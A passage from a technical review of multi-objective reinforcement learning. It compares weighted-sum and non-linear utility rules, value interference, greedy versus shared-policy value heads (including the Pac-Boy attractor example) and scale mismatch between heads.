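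Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested CAGrad, which Kurin and colleagues did not, in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*. They trained PPO on their own version of Meta-World, with thousands of simulations in parallel and ten runs per method. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the algorithms, robots and rewards differ, but CAGrad can be compared with the plain sum within each set. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

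| Test | Success with plain sum | Success with CAGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 10 tasks | 49% | 83% |
| Liu and colleagues, 50 tasks | 36% | 52% |
| Joshi and colleagues, 10 tasks | 87–88% | 79–86% |
| Joshi and colleagues, 50 tasks | 61–65% | 65–71% |

Against a strong baseline, CAGrad's large lead on ten tasks became a small deficit, and its lead on fifty tasks shrank to about four points. Joshi and colleagues write that such methods match or beat the plain sum in every setting, but their own ten-task figures for CAGrad contradict this.

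Another of their findings supports the case against splitting more directly. The tasks' gradients conflicted mainly in the critic and much less in the policy. When the researchers removed the critic and used complete returns from each episode instead, success on fifty tasks rose from 63 to 74 per cent. If value prediction is already the bottleneck, splitting the reward adds to the problem by giving the critic more to predict. However, removing the critic makes individual updates noisier, which the researchers could tolerate because parallel simulation gave them very large batches.

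The evidence from supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, is more mixed. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, ran large experiments on language and vision and found that specialised methods did not improve on what ordinary training could achieve. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, found the same when the tasks were similar, but not when they interfered strongly. In their hardest problem, one network had to predict eleven properties of molecules. On average, an equally weighted sum of the losses did 135.7 per cent worse than separate networks, CAGrad 70.1 per cent worse, and the best specialised method 53.6 per cent worse.

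Yet a sum with well-chosen fixed weights matched the best method, at 53.7 per cent worse. Gama and Grassi took these weights from a run of that same method, so they had to do the specialised training first. Weights from a run with a different learning rate gave less reliable results. *AutoScale* (2025) identifies the effort of finding good weights as the main open problem for weighted sums. In SAC-D, such weights would apply to the heads' prediction errors, so a designer could use them to stop one head from dominating the trunk without changing the agent's objective.

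Memory also becomes a constraint on larger networks, because CAGrad needs a separate gradient for every task. *GCond* (2025) reports that neither CAGrad nor PCGrad could run on an image network within 16 GB of graphics memory, even with one image at a time. SAC-D's critics are far smaller, so speed was the bigger problem for MacGlashan and colleagues.

Their small size may be part of the problem. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, trained critics with up to a billion parameters on many tasks at once and found that gradient conflicts became rarer as the critic grew. They suggest that methods that repair gradients may be unnecessary once the critic is large enough. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, found that an enlarged simple agent outperformed more elaborate designs with the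 same number of parameters, and that enlarging the critic helped more than enlarging the actor. If reward components behave like tasks in this respect, a larger critic could learn the extra predictions without CAGrad.

Nauman and colleagues found that enlarging a standard SAC critic without other changes made it worse. To benefit from a larger critic, they needed a different loss and a network design with built-in normalisation. They also got better results at every size by giving the critic a learned label for the current task than by giving each task its own head. A critic could receive a label for each reward component in the same way, which would keep the separate predictions without separate heads.

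## The case for keeping objectives separate until the end, and what it costs

HRA and SAC-D learn a value for each reward component, but both add the values together to choose an action. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning argue that a weighted sum cannot express some preferences. They say an agent should instead learn a vector of values, one for each objective, and choose actions using a utility function, which turns the vector into a single score. The utility function can be a weighted sum or a non-linear rule, such as scoring each option by its worst objective.

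*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) uses a small grid world called DST-Mixed, in which a submarine searches for treasure while trying to save time. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. DST-Mixed has ten deterministic Pareto-optimal policies. Maximizing a weighted sum of treasure and time can find only four of them, whatever the weights.

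The other six lie in concave parts of the Pareto front. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two objectives. All three are Pareto-optimal. With weights w and 1 − w, their weighted scores are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). One of the two extreme policies always scores at least 5, so no weights select the middle one. But a user who judges each policy by its lower score would prefer the middle one, because its lower score is 4 and the others' is 0.

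Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained agents on a version of the submarine task in which the whole Pareto front is concave. Their agents stored values in tables rather than neural networks. With 11 sets of weights, the weighted sum found two of the ten Pareto-optimal policies, both at the extremes. The non-linear Chebyshev rule, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, found three. Pareto Q-learning, which learns many policies at once and compares them by Pareto dominance, found nine. But on a larger task with three objectives, the weighted sum found more solutions than the Chebyshev rule, and Pareto Q-learning could not handle the number of states and actions.

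### The average outcome or each outcome

An agent can also get around a dent in the Pareto front by choosing between policies at random. If it flips a coin between the policies that score (10, 0) and (0, 10), its average result is (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the achievable averages form a convex shape whose corners are deterministic policies. Weighted sums can therefore find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random, as *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends the weighted sum on similar grounds, and also because it works with standard single-reward algorithms.

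This defence is incomplete because, with equal weights, the coin flip and both extreme policies all score 5, so the weighted sum gives no reason to choose the balanced mixture over either extreme. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, also warns that it may be unrealistic to assume the agent can use every random policy.

Whether the coin flip is a good solution at all depends on what the user cares about. Under the worst-objective rule, its average outcome of (5, 5) scores 5. But every single attempt ends at (10, 0) or (0, 10) and scores 0. If G is the vector of returns from one attempt and u is the utility function, the two criteria are:

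- the utility of the average outcome, u(E[G]), which favours the coin flip (5 against 4)
- the average utility of outcomes, E[u(G)], which favours the policy that always scores (4, 4) (4 against 0).

If u is a weighted sum, the two are equal.

In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company that processes thousands of videos a day and cares about its average power use and delay. By contrast, a patient who receives a treatment once cares about their own outcome, not the average over all patients. A third criterion applies the utility function at every step and adds up the results. It suits car collisions, because the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, so many gentle bumps do less harm than one hard crash. Some problems involve all three criteria. For workers who handle toxic substances, the dose over a day, a month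 or several years can each do harm, but Mertens and colleagues note that current methods optimise for only one of these timescales at a time.

### Is a single reward enough?

Other researchers think a single number is enough. The reward hypothesis, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines, holds that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of one reward. In "Reward Is Enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward could account for intelligence in general. They argued that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They also argued that solving the general problem covers special cases such as multi-objective learning, while methods built for a special case usually don't generalise.

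In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that vectors are the general case, because a single reward is a vector with one component. They object that weighted combinations miss solutions on the concave parts of the Pareto front, and that no single score can represent a strict priority, such as a rule that no gain in speed makes up for any loss of safety. An agent that receives a vector can also learn about objectives that do not matter yet, so it can adapt quickly if its goals change.

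The objection about dents applies to weighted sums, but not to every way of combining objectives into one reward. If the agent's state includes its running total for each objective, the designer can give it no reward until the attempt ends, and then a reward equal to the utility of the totals. *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function* (Peng, Pauwels and Baier, 2025) shows that the best policy for this reward is also the one with the highest average utility of outcomes. A single reward can often handle strict priorities too. If there are only finitely many possible outcomes, a large enough weight on safety ranks them in the same order as a rule that always puts safety first.

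A single reward fails when the user cares about the utility of the average outcome. The expected reward of a coin flip between two policies is the average of their expected rewards, so it can't exceed both. But the coin flip scores 5 under the worst-objective rule, while each policy alone scores 0. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves a different limit, which is that for some tasks no reward that depends only on the current situation can express what the designer wants.

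The argument about changing goals applies even if a single reward can express the designer's current preferences perfectly, because an agent trained only on that reward would have learned little about the preferences the designer might have later. But the theoretical case for vector rewards is weak when the designer's preferences are fixed and the designer cares about individual outcomes.

### Keeping track of past rewards

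Non-linear utility can leave the agent with no best policy. Rodriguez-Soto (2026) proves in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that this can happen in a task with finitely many states and actions, even if utility rises with every objective. Suppose the utility function mostly favours speed but adds a large bonus if the average amount of treasure is above zero. The agent can always improve by collecting treasure a little less often, but it loses the bonus if it stops altogether.

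A more common drawback is that the agent has to keep a record of its past rewards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) describes a two-step task scored by the worst-objective rule. The first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random. On the second step, the agent chooses between the same two rewards. If it has a record of the first reward, it can choose the other one and score 4 every time. Without that record, it chooses wrongly half the time and scores 2 on average.

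Unlike an ordinary agent, this agent still needs its reward signal after training, because its policy depends on the running totals of its rewards. Providing that signal is easy in a video game but harder for a robot, whose rewards in the laboratory may come from motion-capture equipment or thermal cameras that are not available elsewhere.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a second model to predict the missing rewards. But this model would predict the average of the first step's rewards, (2, 2), which does not identify the reward the agent received. In a version of the task with a safe alternative that always totals (3, 3), an agent trained with real rewards and deployed with predicted ones still scores 2 on average. An agent trained with predicted rewards from the start learns to take the safe alternative and scores 3. Losing access to the real rewards therefore reduces the achievable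 utility by at least a quarter in this example.

### Value function interference

Learning a vector of values can also make the agent choose the wrong action, because Q-values are averages and the utility of an average can differ from the average utility. Vamplew and colleagues call this problem value function interference. In their example, utility is twice the first objective minus the product of the other two objectives, which are always negative. Two moderate losses therefore reduce utility more than one small and one large loss with the same total.

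| Outcome | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (7, −1, −5) | 14 − 5 | 9 |
| (7, −5, −1) | 14 − 5 | 9 |
| Average of these two: (7, −3, −3) | 14 − 9 | 5 |
| (8, −3, −3) | 16 − 9 | 7 |

Suppose one action leads to either of the first two outcomes with equal probability, and a second action always leads to (8, −3, −3), which is worth 7. The first action is worth 9 every time, but the agent learns its average outcome, which scores 5, so it chooses the second action. That choice is right for a user who cares about the average outcome but wrong for one who cares about each attempt.

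The researchers ran 100 training trials of a tabular Q-learning agent on this task for each combination of learning rate and initial exploration rate, with 500 episodes per trial. At learning rates of 0.7 or below, the agent ended with the wrong action in all but one trial. Only very high learning rates worked, and these are unlikely to suit more complex tasks with random outcomes.

Interference can occur even when nothing in the environment is random. In a second task, the agent first chooses between state B and state C. In B, two actions lead to the two outcomes worth 9. In C, the better action leads to (8, −3, −3). Q-learning usually breaks ties at random, so in B the agent takes each action about half the time. The learned value of going to B moves towards (7, −3, −3), so the agent goes to C. This cannot happen with a weighted sum, because any average of two vectors with equal scores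 has the same score. Even with a weighted sum, objectives can still interfere in other ways during policy training.

One remedy is to break ties the same way every time. When the agent always took the lower-numbered of two tied actions, it ended with the wrong policy in 1,493 fewer trials than with random tie-breaking, a drop equal to almost 30 per cent of all trials. The lower-numbered first action happens to lead to B, so this rule might have helped by steering the agent in the right direction. But the opposite rule also reduced the number of wrong outcomes, by 1,385, so more than 90 per cent of the improvement came from removing the randomness.

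Some settings still produced the wrong policy in every trial. Vamplew and colleagues suspected that the agent kept changing its preferred action in B while its estimates settled, which would mix the two outcomes just as random tie-breaking does. To check, they returned to random tie-breaking and lowered one tied outcome's value on the first objective by 0.0001. Almost all trials then ended with the best policy.

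The example seems to depend on exact ties, which are probably rare in practice. But these agents used precise tables, while a neural network's estimates are noisy. The researchers cite earlier work showing that DQN changes its preferred actions very often during training, so a gap much larger than 0.0001 might not protect such an agent.

### Overestimated values

Q-learning also tends to overestimate values, a problem SAC's paired critics are meant to counter. If it overestimates every value by the same amount δ, the weighted sum of two objectives rises by (w₁ + w₂)δ for every action. This doesn't change the ranking of the actions, so the error does no harm.

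A threshold rule offers no such protection. Suppose the submarine's user sets utility equal to the treasure score if the time score is at least −13, and to the time score otherwise. A policy with a treasure score of 18.5 and a time score of −14 misses the limit, so its utility is −14. If the agent overestimates every score by 2.5, the time score appears to be −11.5, which is within the limit, and the utility appears to be 21. In DST-Mixed, this error moves the policy from eighth place to first.

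Vamplew and colleagues measured the effect by adding errors to the true values of the ten DST-Mixed policies and recording which policy each rule selected. They made 1,000 choices per rule at each size of error, with randomly drawn weights or thresholds. Equal errors never changed the weighted sum's choice. The threshold rule often selected the wrong policy even when the errors were tiny, and almost always did when they were large. The Chebyshev rule fell in between.

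The weighted sum's perfect record overstates its advantage, because real errors are rarely equal for every action. When errors varied between policies and objectives, the weighted sum also made mistakes, but it was still considerably more reliable than the threshold rule.

### Tests with neural networks

These experiments were all small. The interference experiments used tables instead of neural networks, and the overestimation experiments involved no learning. They show that both problems can occur, but not how often they harm deep agents.

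El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025) provide some evidence on overestimation in *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*. They trained neural networks to control simulated robots, scored each objective from 0 to 1, and combined the Q-values with non-linear rules such as the geometric mean. The geometric mean of two values is the square root of their product, so the combined score is close to zero if either objective's value is.

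Overestimating every value by the same amount can change the ranking under this rule too. Suppose one action has values of 0.01 and 0.81, and another has 0.2 for both. Their geometric means are 0.09 and 0.2, so the second action is better. If the agent overestimates every value by 0.15, the means become 0.39 and 0.35, and the agent prefers the first action.

El Mabsout and colleagues call overestimation "particularly critical" for their method. On the one-legged robot Hopper, they deliberately weakened the smoothing that normally keeps the critic's targets stable. After 38,000 steps, the average error in the Q-values was 0.627, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a second loss that pulls each prediction towards the return the robot actually received reduced the error to 0.146. The test measured only errors in the values, so it does not show how much the overestimation worsened the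 robot's choice of actions.

The non-linear rule was still worth using. After 48,000 steps, Hopper averaged 2,289 on the task's original reward with the rule and 750 without it, over ten runs. Without the rule, robots often earned about 1,000 by standing still. Under the rule, standing still scored close to zero because every part of the robot had to move forward. The method learned quickly, but El Mabsout and colleagues acknowledge that its final performance was lower. The second loss also adds another setting to tune.

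There is less evidence on interference in deep networks, and it comes mainly from methods designed to avoid it. One approach is to learn the probability of each outcome vector instead of the average. An agent that has learned that (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1) are equally likely can apply the utility function to each and get the correct answer, 9. *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization* (2024) uses this kind of critic to plan maintenance.

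Another approach, used by Peng and colleagues, is to train a critic to predict the final utility directly from the current state and the running totals. They tested it on Fishwood, a 13-step task in which each fish counts only if the agent also has two pieces of wood. The method reached an average utility of about 1.4, compared with about 1.3 for a critic that learns probabilities, although that critic had reached 1.4 in earlier work. No agent in the comparison learned an ordinary vector of average values, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm interference would have done.

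Theoretical papers also disagree about how much the form of the utility function matters. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that it doesn't affect whether on-policy deep actor-critic methods can solve a problem. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that it does affect how much data they need. When the goal is to maximize the utility of the average return, the policy update depends on the slope of the utility function at the true average. The agent estimates that average from a limited sample, which biases the update if the function is non-linear. The paper offers a sampling method that controls this bias.

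Predicting utility directly avoids interference but loses much of the benefit of separate values. The critic outputs a single number, which doesn't show what each objective contributes, and it must be retrained if the user's preferences change.

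## Whose future behaviour does each head assume?

Whether a designer adds up the heads or combines them with a non-linear rule, each head predicts rewards that depend on what the agent does later. The difference between separately greedy heads and shared-policy heads comes down to one term in the training target. Suppose the agent earns a reward rₖ for component k and arrives in state s′. The target for head k is then one of these:

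- separately greedy: yₖ = rₖ + γ max Qₖ(s′, a′), which uses the next action that is best for head k
- shared policy: yₖ = rₖ + γ Qₖ(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action with the highest composite value, w₁Q₁(s′, a′) + … + wₘQₘ(s′, a′).

The weighted sum of the shared-policy targets is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the ordinary Q-learning target for the composite value Q. If the weights are positive, the weighted sum of the greedy targets is at least as large, and it is larger whenever no single next action is best for every head.

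### Where the problem came from

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent from subagents that each had their own reward and learning process. A central arbitrator added up the subagents' Q-values and took the action with the highest total. The agent reached an optimal policy for the whole task if the subagents learned with Sarsa, but not if they used Q-learning. Sarsa's target is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, so all the subagents evaluate the same behaviour. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a subagent using Q-learning predicts what would happen if it chose every later action, but the arbitrator makes those choices.

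Sprague and Ballard, in *Eye Movements for Reward Maximization*, used the same kind of sum for a simulated person walking along a pavement. The walker had three goals (staying on the pavement, avoiding obstacles and picking up litter) and chose every 300 milliseconds whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. They trained separate Q-values for each goal with Sarsa, which they chose because it had worked well with approximate values for continuous quantities such as distance and angle.

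Each goal's values depended on only two numbers, which for litter were the distance and angle to the nearest piece. This kept learning simple but caused a problem, which Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*. Whether the walker turns towards the litter may depend on an obstacle in the way, but the litter values contain no information about obstacles, so they can't accurately predict what the walker will do next.

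Laroche and colleagues compared three assumptions about the agent's later behaviour. An "egocentric" head predicts returns as if the agent will always choose the actions that head rates highest. An "empathic" head predicts them as if the agent will follow the policy shared by all the heads, and an "agnostic" head as if the agent will move at random.

### An agent that never moves

The two-move robot example at the start showed that the predictions of greedy heads can add up to more than any behaviour earns. This overestimate can also change which action looks best. Suppose an agent on a grid can move one square or stay put, and three fruits lie d steps away, one each to the north, east and west. Each fruit is worth 1 when eaten, so a head that assumes the agent will go straight to its fruit predicts γ^(d−1). The table gives values in units of γ^(d−1).

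| Head | Move north | Stay put |
|---|---|---|
| North fruit | 1 | γ |
| East fruit | γ² | γ |
| West fruit | γ² | γ |
| Total | 1 + 2γ² | 3γ |
| Total at γ = 0.9 | 2.62 | 2.70 |

Moving north takes the agent a step closer to one fruit but a step further from the other two. For the heads that track those two, the move uses one step and making up for it takes another, so their values are multiplied by γ². Staying put delays each head's reward by only one step. Moving east or west scores the same as moving north, and moving south is worse for every head. At γ = 0.9, the agent therefore stays put. Nothing has changed on the next step, so it stays again and never eats any fruit.

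The agent stays where it is whenever 3γ is greater than 1 + 2γ². This holds for every γ between 0.5 and 1, whatever the distance d, because the difference between the two sides is (2γ − 1)(1 − γ). Laroche and colleagues give a version with fruits two steps away and a wall to the south, in which the agent walks into the wall forever.

They call such a state an attractor and compare it with Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water. A coin toss would save the donkey because its options are equally good, but the agent strictly prefers to stay, so random disturbances don't help. With γ = 0.9 and the fruits initially at least two steps away, if something pushes the agent one step north, going back scores 2.70 and continuing north scores 2.57, so it goes back.

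Shared-policy heads avoid the trap because they all predict rewards from the same route. With fruits two steps away and γ = 0.9, the best route eats them on steps 2, 6 and 10. In the table's units, that route is worth 1 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁸, or about 2.09. Staying put first delays the same rewards by a step, which reduces their value to 1.88. The greedy heads predict 2.70 for staying, but the agent could earn that only by setting off in three directions at once.

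### A stable answer to the wrong question

The agent will stand still even if training is stable and every greedy head learns its target with zero loss. Laroche and colleagues note that the heads' final values depend on the information each head receives and on what it assumes about later behaviour, but not on the optimisation algorithm. Lowering the learning rate would therefore only make the heads reach the same wrong values more slowly.

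Multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't help either, because both totals in the table change in proportion. Giving the fruits different weights can get the agent to move, but it also changes the task. Moving north beats staying only if the north fruit's weight is more than γ times the combined weight of the other two. At γ = 0.9, the north fruit's weight would have to be more than 1.8 times that of each of the others.

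A designer could detect the problem by comparing the predicted return with the return the agent receives. In the example, the heads predict 2.70 units on every step, but the agent earns nothing. More training does not close this gap, because each head computes its own targets as if the agent were about to set off.

Laroche and colleagues proved that a low enough γ prevents attractors if every move can be undone and no reward is negative. γ must be at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions, so the limit is one-third with four actions. They also proved that there are no attractors in tasks where no action is worse for any component than wasting a turn. This is true of some scheduling problems, where work on one job doesn't undo progress on another, but not of navigation, where a step towards one place is often a step away from another.

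They tested the three kinds of head in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man. The maze has 76 positions, and each of the 75 possible fruit locations has a 50 per cent chance of holding a fruit at the start. Two ghosts move at random, and touching one costs 10 points. Each fruit location had its own head, whose only inputs were the agent's position and whether that fruit was still there.

| Assumption about later behaviour | γ | Result |
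|---|---|---|
| Separately greedy | 0.9 | Went to the centre and stayed there until a ghost came close |
| Separately greedy | 0.4 | Near-optimal |
| Random | 0.9 | Better than the stuck agent, but rarely ate all the fruit |
| Shared policy | 0.9 | Near-optimal |

The two agents with γ = 0.9, one with greedy heads and one with shared-policy heads, differ only in the future behaviour their heads assume. This is good evidence that the assumption caused the freezing, though it comes from one small game. The agent that froze avoided ghosts perfectly but barely outscored a simple linear Q-learner.

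Greedy heads with γ = 0.4 learned slightly faster than shared-policy heads and tended to finish the game about 20 turns sooner. Going to the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this maze, so the agent lost little by ignoring distant ones. But a fruit ten steps away is worth only 0.0003 at γ = 0.4, compared with 0.39 at γ = 0.9. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the greedy agent could no longer reliably detect distant fruit. The shared-policy agent did better even when its noise had 100 times the variance.

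### Assuming that the agent moves at random

The random-policy target replaces the maximum with an average over all n actions:

yₖ = rₖ + (γ/n) Σ Qₖ(s′, a′).

The heads' values add up exactly because all the heads evaluate the same random policy. This target also can't create the fruit trap. Suppose the random policy's value in the current state is V, and V is positive. Staying put for no reward is worth γV, which is less than V. Since V is the average of the action values, at least one action is worth V or more, and that action is better than staying put.

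The agent still chooses the action with the highest total, so it doesn't move at random itself. Its policy is better than random but can be far from optimal. Van Seijen and colleagues found that this policy worked surprisingly well in many navigation tasks. A random walker is more likely to reach a nearby fruit soon than a distant one, so actions that lead towards food usually have higher values.

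The random-policy target works badly where one wrong move brings a large penalty. Suppose a narrow bridge has fruit at the far end. From the middle of the bridge, one move reaches the fruit for a reward of 1, two moves end in the water for a reward of −10 each, and the fourth ends the attempt with no reward. Moving at random therefore earns an average of (1 − 10 − 10 + 0)/4 = −4.75, so an agent with random-policy values would not step onto the bridge, even though once there it would always choose the fruit and earn 1. In Pac-Boy, the same excessive caution kept the agent from collecting fruit near the ghosts efficiently.

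### The defence of greedy heads

Greedy heads can learn off-policy, from experience that a different policy collected. Van Seijen and colleagues relied on this to train all their heads in parallel on one stream of experience. On the fruit task, that experience came from an agent moving at random. By their convergence theorem, which Laroche and colleagues restate, greedy heads settle on fixed values under any fixed aggregator. The main condition is that each head's inputs contain enough information to predict how those inputs will change.

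A greedy head's target also doesn't change when the other heads change. In the walking-robot example, if the falls head initially predicts no risk, the long stride scores 2.45 and is the preferred move. Once the falls head has learned the risk, the long stride scores 0.65 and the short step 0.95, so the preference switches. A shared-policy forward head then switches from its value for the long stride, 3.9, to its value for the short step, 1.9. Its target for the previous move drops by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, although nothing about forward progress has changed. A greedy forward head would have used 3.9 throughout.

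The greedy target may also be easier to learn. Laroche and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits, where they could calculate the correct values. They trained networks to reproduce the values of 1,000 random situations, which removed the effects of exploration and bootstrapping. With exact values, the optimal target led to much better play than the greedy heads' total. But when networks learned the values from so few examples, the greedy total led to better play. It was easier to learn even for a network with a single output, and faster still to learn with one output per fruit. However, performance fell sharply as γ approached 1, which Laroche and colleagues attribute to attractors.

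So greedy heads can be a reasonable choice when data are scarce, γ is low and the components rarely conflict. But the first two arguments for them are weaker than they look. A shared-policy head can also learn off-policy. Unlike Sarsa, it doesn't need the action the agent actually took next, because it can use a\*, which it can calculate for any stored experience. And although the separate targets may jump, their weighted sum is the ordinary Q-learning target, so splitting doesn't add any movement to the target for the total.

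A stronger argument concerns heads that receive only part of the state. Laroche and colleagues proved that shared-policy heads reach the optimal policy if every head receives the full state. If a head receives less, it can only estimate what the agent will do next, and the proof no longer holds. In Pac-Boy, their heads received only part of the state and still learned well, and the researchers never saw a run fail to converge. Giving every head the full state would meet the proof's condition, but it would lose much of the simplification that van Seijen and colleagues wanted from splitting the reward.

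### How later designs choose the next action

Most later designs with value heads in this line of work use a shared policy. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares the targets of the Hybrid Reward Architecture with those of RD², a 2020 method. The main difference is that RD² uses the same action in every head's target, the one with the highest summed value. The paper's own method does the same, but learns the joint distribution of the components' returns instead of only their averages.

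| Design | Next action used in each head's target |
|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture, greedy version | The best action for that head |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture, random version | An average over all actions |
| Q-decomposition with Sarsa | The action the agent takes |
| RD² and Zhang and colleagues | The action with the highest total |
| Two-legged robot critic (2021) | The action the actor chooses |
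| *Orchestrated Value Mapping* | The action with the highest total |

For the two-legged robot, Huang and colleagues replaced each head's separate maximum with the actor's next action. They objected that greedy heads each follow a different policy and ignore how the other components affect the total. This fix is easy in an actor-critic method, which already has one policy to supply the next action for every head.

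*Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* extends the shared target to heads that learn transformed values. A logarithm, for example, can make very large and very small rewards easier to learn together, but it works only for positive numbers, so one head can learn the positive rewards and another the size of the negative ones. Both heads use the next action that is best for the original total. The paper proves convergence for a broad class of such methods, in which all heads use the same discount factor and learning rates.

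These designs provide little experimental evidence about the target itself. Zhang and colleagues' method outperformed the Hybrid Reward Architecture on Atari games, but it also used a different loss and learned whole distributions, so the gain could have come from either change. The case for the shared target rests mainly on the proofs and small tests such as Pac-Boy.

Simpkins and Isbell avoid the problem in another way. Their system, Arbi-Q, has an arbitrator that learns which module should choose the next action, instead of adding up the modules' values. They tested it on a grid where a rabbit has to find food and avoid a wolf. The arbitrator can learn to let the wolf module choose when the wolf is near and the food module choose otherwise. Arbi-Q performed equally well whether its modules used Sarsa or Q-learning, because it never adds predictions based on different future behaviour.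 But the designer has to write a separate reward for the arbitrator, and the agent can't choose a compromise action that no module ranks first.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, with a shared target, repeated exact updates bring the heads' total to its optimal value, but the proof doesn't cover the separate heads. Suppose one action is worth 3 on the first component and 0 on the second, and another is worth 0 and 3, so their totals tie. If the agent switches between them, the total doesn't change, but the first head's prediction for the state before them moves back and forth between 3γ and 0.

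## Scale mismatch between value heads

Heads that evaluate the same policy can still predict numbers of very different sizes. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet earns 10 points, while the fourth ghost eaten after a power pellet earns 1,600. This mismatch can do harm in two ways. A head with large values can outweigh the others when the agent chooses an action, even if every head is accurate. During training, a head with large errors can dominate the updates to the shared trunk and leave the other heads inaccurate.

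A change of units shows how the two problems differ. Suppose a designer measures the walking robot's energy use in joules instead of kilojoules and divides its weight by 1,000. The weighted energy values stay the same, so an agent with accurate heads behaves exactly as before, but the energy head now has to learn numbers 1,000 times as large. Raising the weight without changing the units changes which actions the agent prefers, but not the scale of the numbers the head has to learn.

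### When ghosts outweigh the last pellets

An early version of the Hybrid Reward Architecture for Ms. Pac-Man improved quickly to about 10,000 points, and then its score began to fall. Van Seijen and colleagues reviewed its games and found that it had trouble finishing levels. When only a few pellets remained, the values for avoiding ghosts overwhelmed the values for eating pellets. The heads were tables with no shared trunk, so a head with large values couldn't disrupt another head's training, and the failure lay entirely in how the agent combined the heads' values.

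Suppose only one pellet remains, to the left of Ms. Pac-Man, and a distant ghost is slightly closer on that side. The tables hold values between 0 and 1. The original agent multiplied the pellet's values by 10 and the ghost's by −1,000.

| | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| Value of reaching the pellet | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Value of reaching the ghost | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Original total | 1.4 − 20 = −18.6 | 1.0 − 19 = −18.0 |
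| Total after the fix | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 | 0 − 0.19 = −0.19 |

The original agent moves right, away from the pellet, because going left gains 0.4 from the pellet and loses 1 from the ghost. With fifty such pellets on the left, the gain would be 20 and the agent would go left. According to van Seijen and colleagues, the agent also avoided ghosts more strongly as it learned more, which is why its score fell instead of levelling off.

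Normalising the point-scoring heads to between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost multiplier to −10 fixed the problem. In the last row of the table, the normalised values are assumed to be 1 for the better move for points and 0 for the worse move. With this fix the score kept growing, although more slowly at first. Games without normalisation tended to last longer, so they gave the tables more updates per game.

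The fix changed the trade-off between points and safety without making any prediction more accurate. The size of the change varied by situation, because the last pellet now counts for as much as a whole screen of them. This helped partly because the original sum left out the points on the next level, which opens when the last pellet is cleared. The agent had heads only for objects already on the screen. The tables also held values for a random policy, which exaggerate the danger of ghosts. It is therefore not always a fault for one head to outweigh the others. If the weights and values are right, a serious risk of falling should outweigh a little forward progress.

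### How a large head takes over the trunk

The training problem follows from the gradient of the squared error. Let h be the trunk's output for some state, and let head k predict Qₖ = uₖ · h, where uₖ is the head's own weights. If its target is yₖ, its loss is ½(Qₖ − yₖ)², and the gradient that reaches the trunk's parameters θ is

(Qₖ − yₖ) × uₖ · ∂h/∂θ.

Multiplying the component's reward by c makes the trunk's gradient about c times as large at the start of training, because the head's weights and predictions are small whatever the reward and only the error grows. As the head learns to predict returns c times as large, its weights must also grow by a factor of about c. An error of a given percentage is c times as large too, so the gradient is now about c² times as large. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) derives this quadratic growth.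 Doubling the targets quadruples the updates to the lower layers "for no clear reason", because the last layer can already provide the right scale.

In an example with c = 100, the trunk has a single output, h = 1, and the correct values for its two heads are 1 and 100. The last column shows the size of each head's error multiplied by its weight.

| Stage | Correct value | Head's weight | Error | Gradient reaching the trunk |
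|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Start | 100 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 9.99 |
| Later | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Later | 100 | 90 | 10 | 900 |

In the later stage, both heads' predictions are 10 per cent too low, but the large head's gradient is 10,000 times the small one's. The gradients would be equal only if the large head's error fell from 10 to 0.001, which noise in the returns would usually prevent. Training can still adjust the small head's own weights, but the head must use the features the trunk has learned for the large head.

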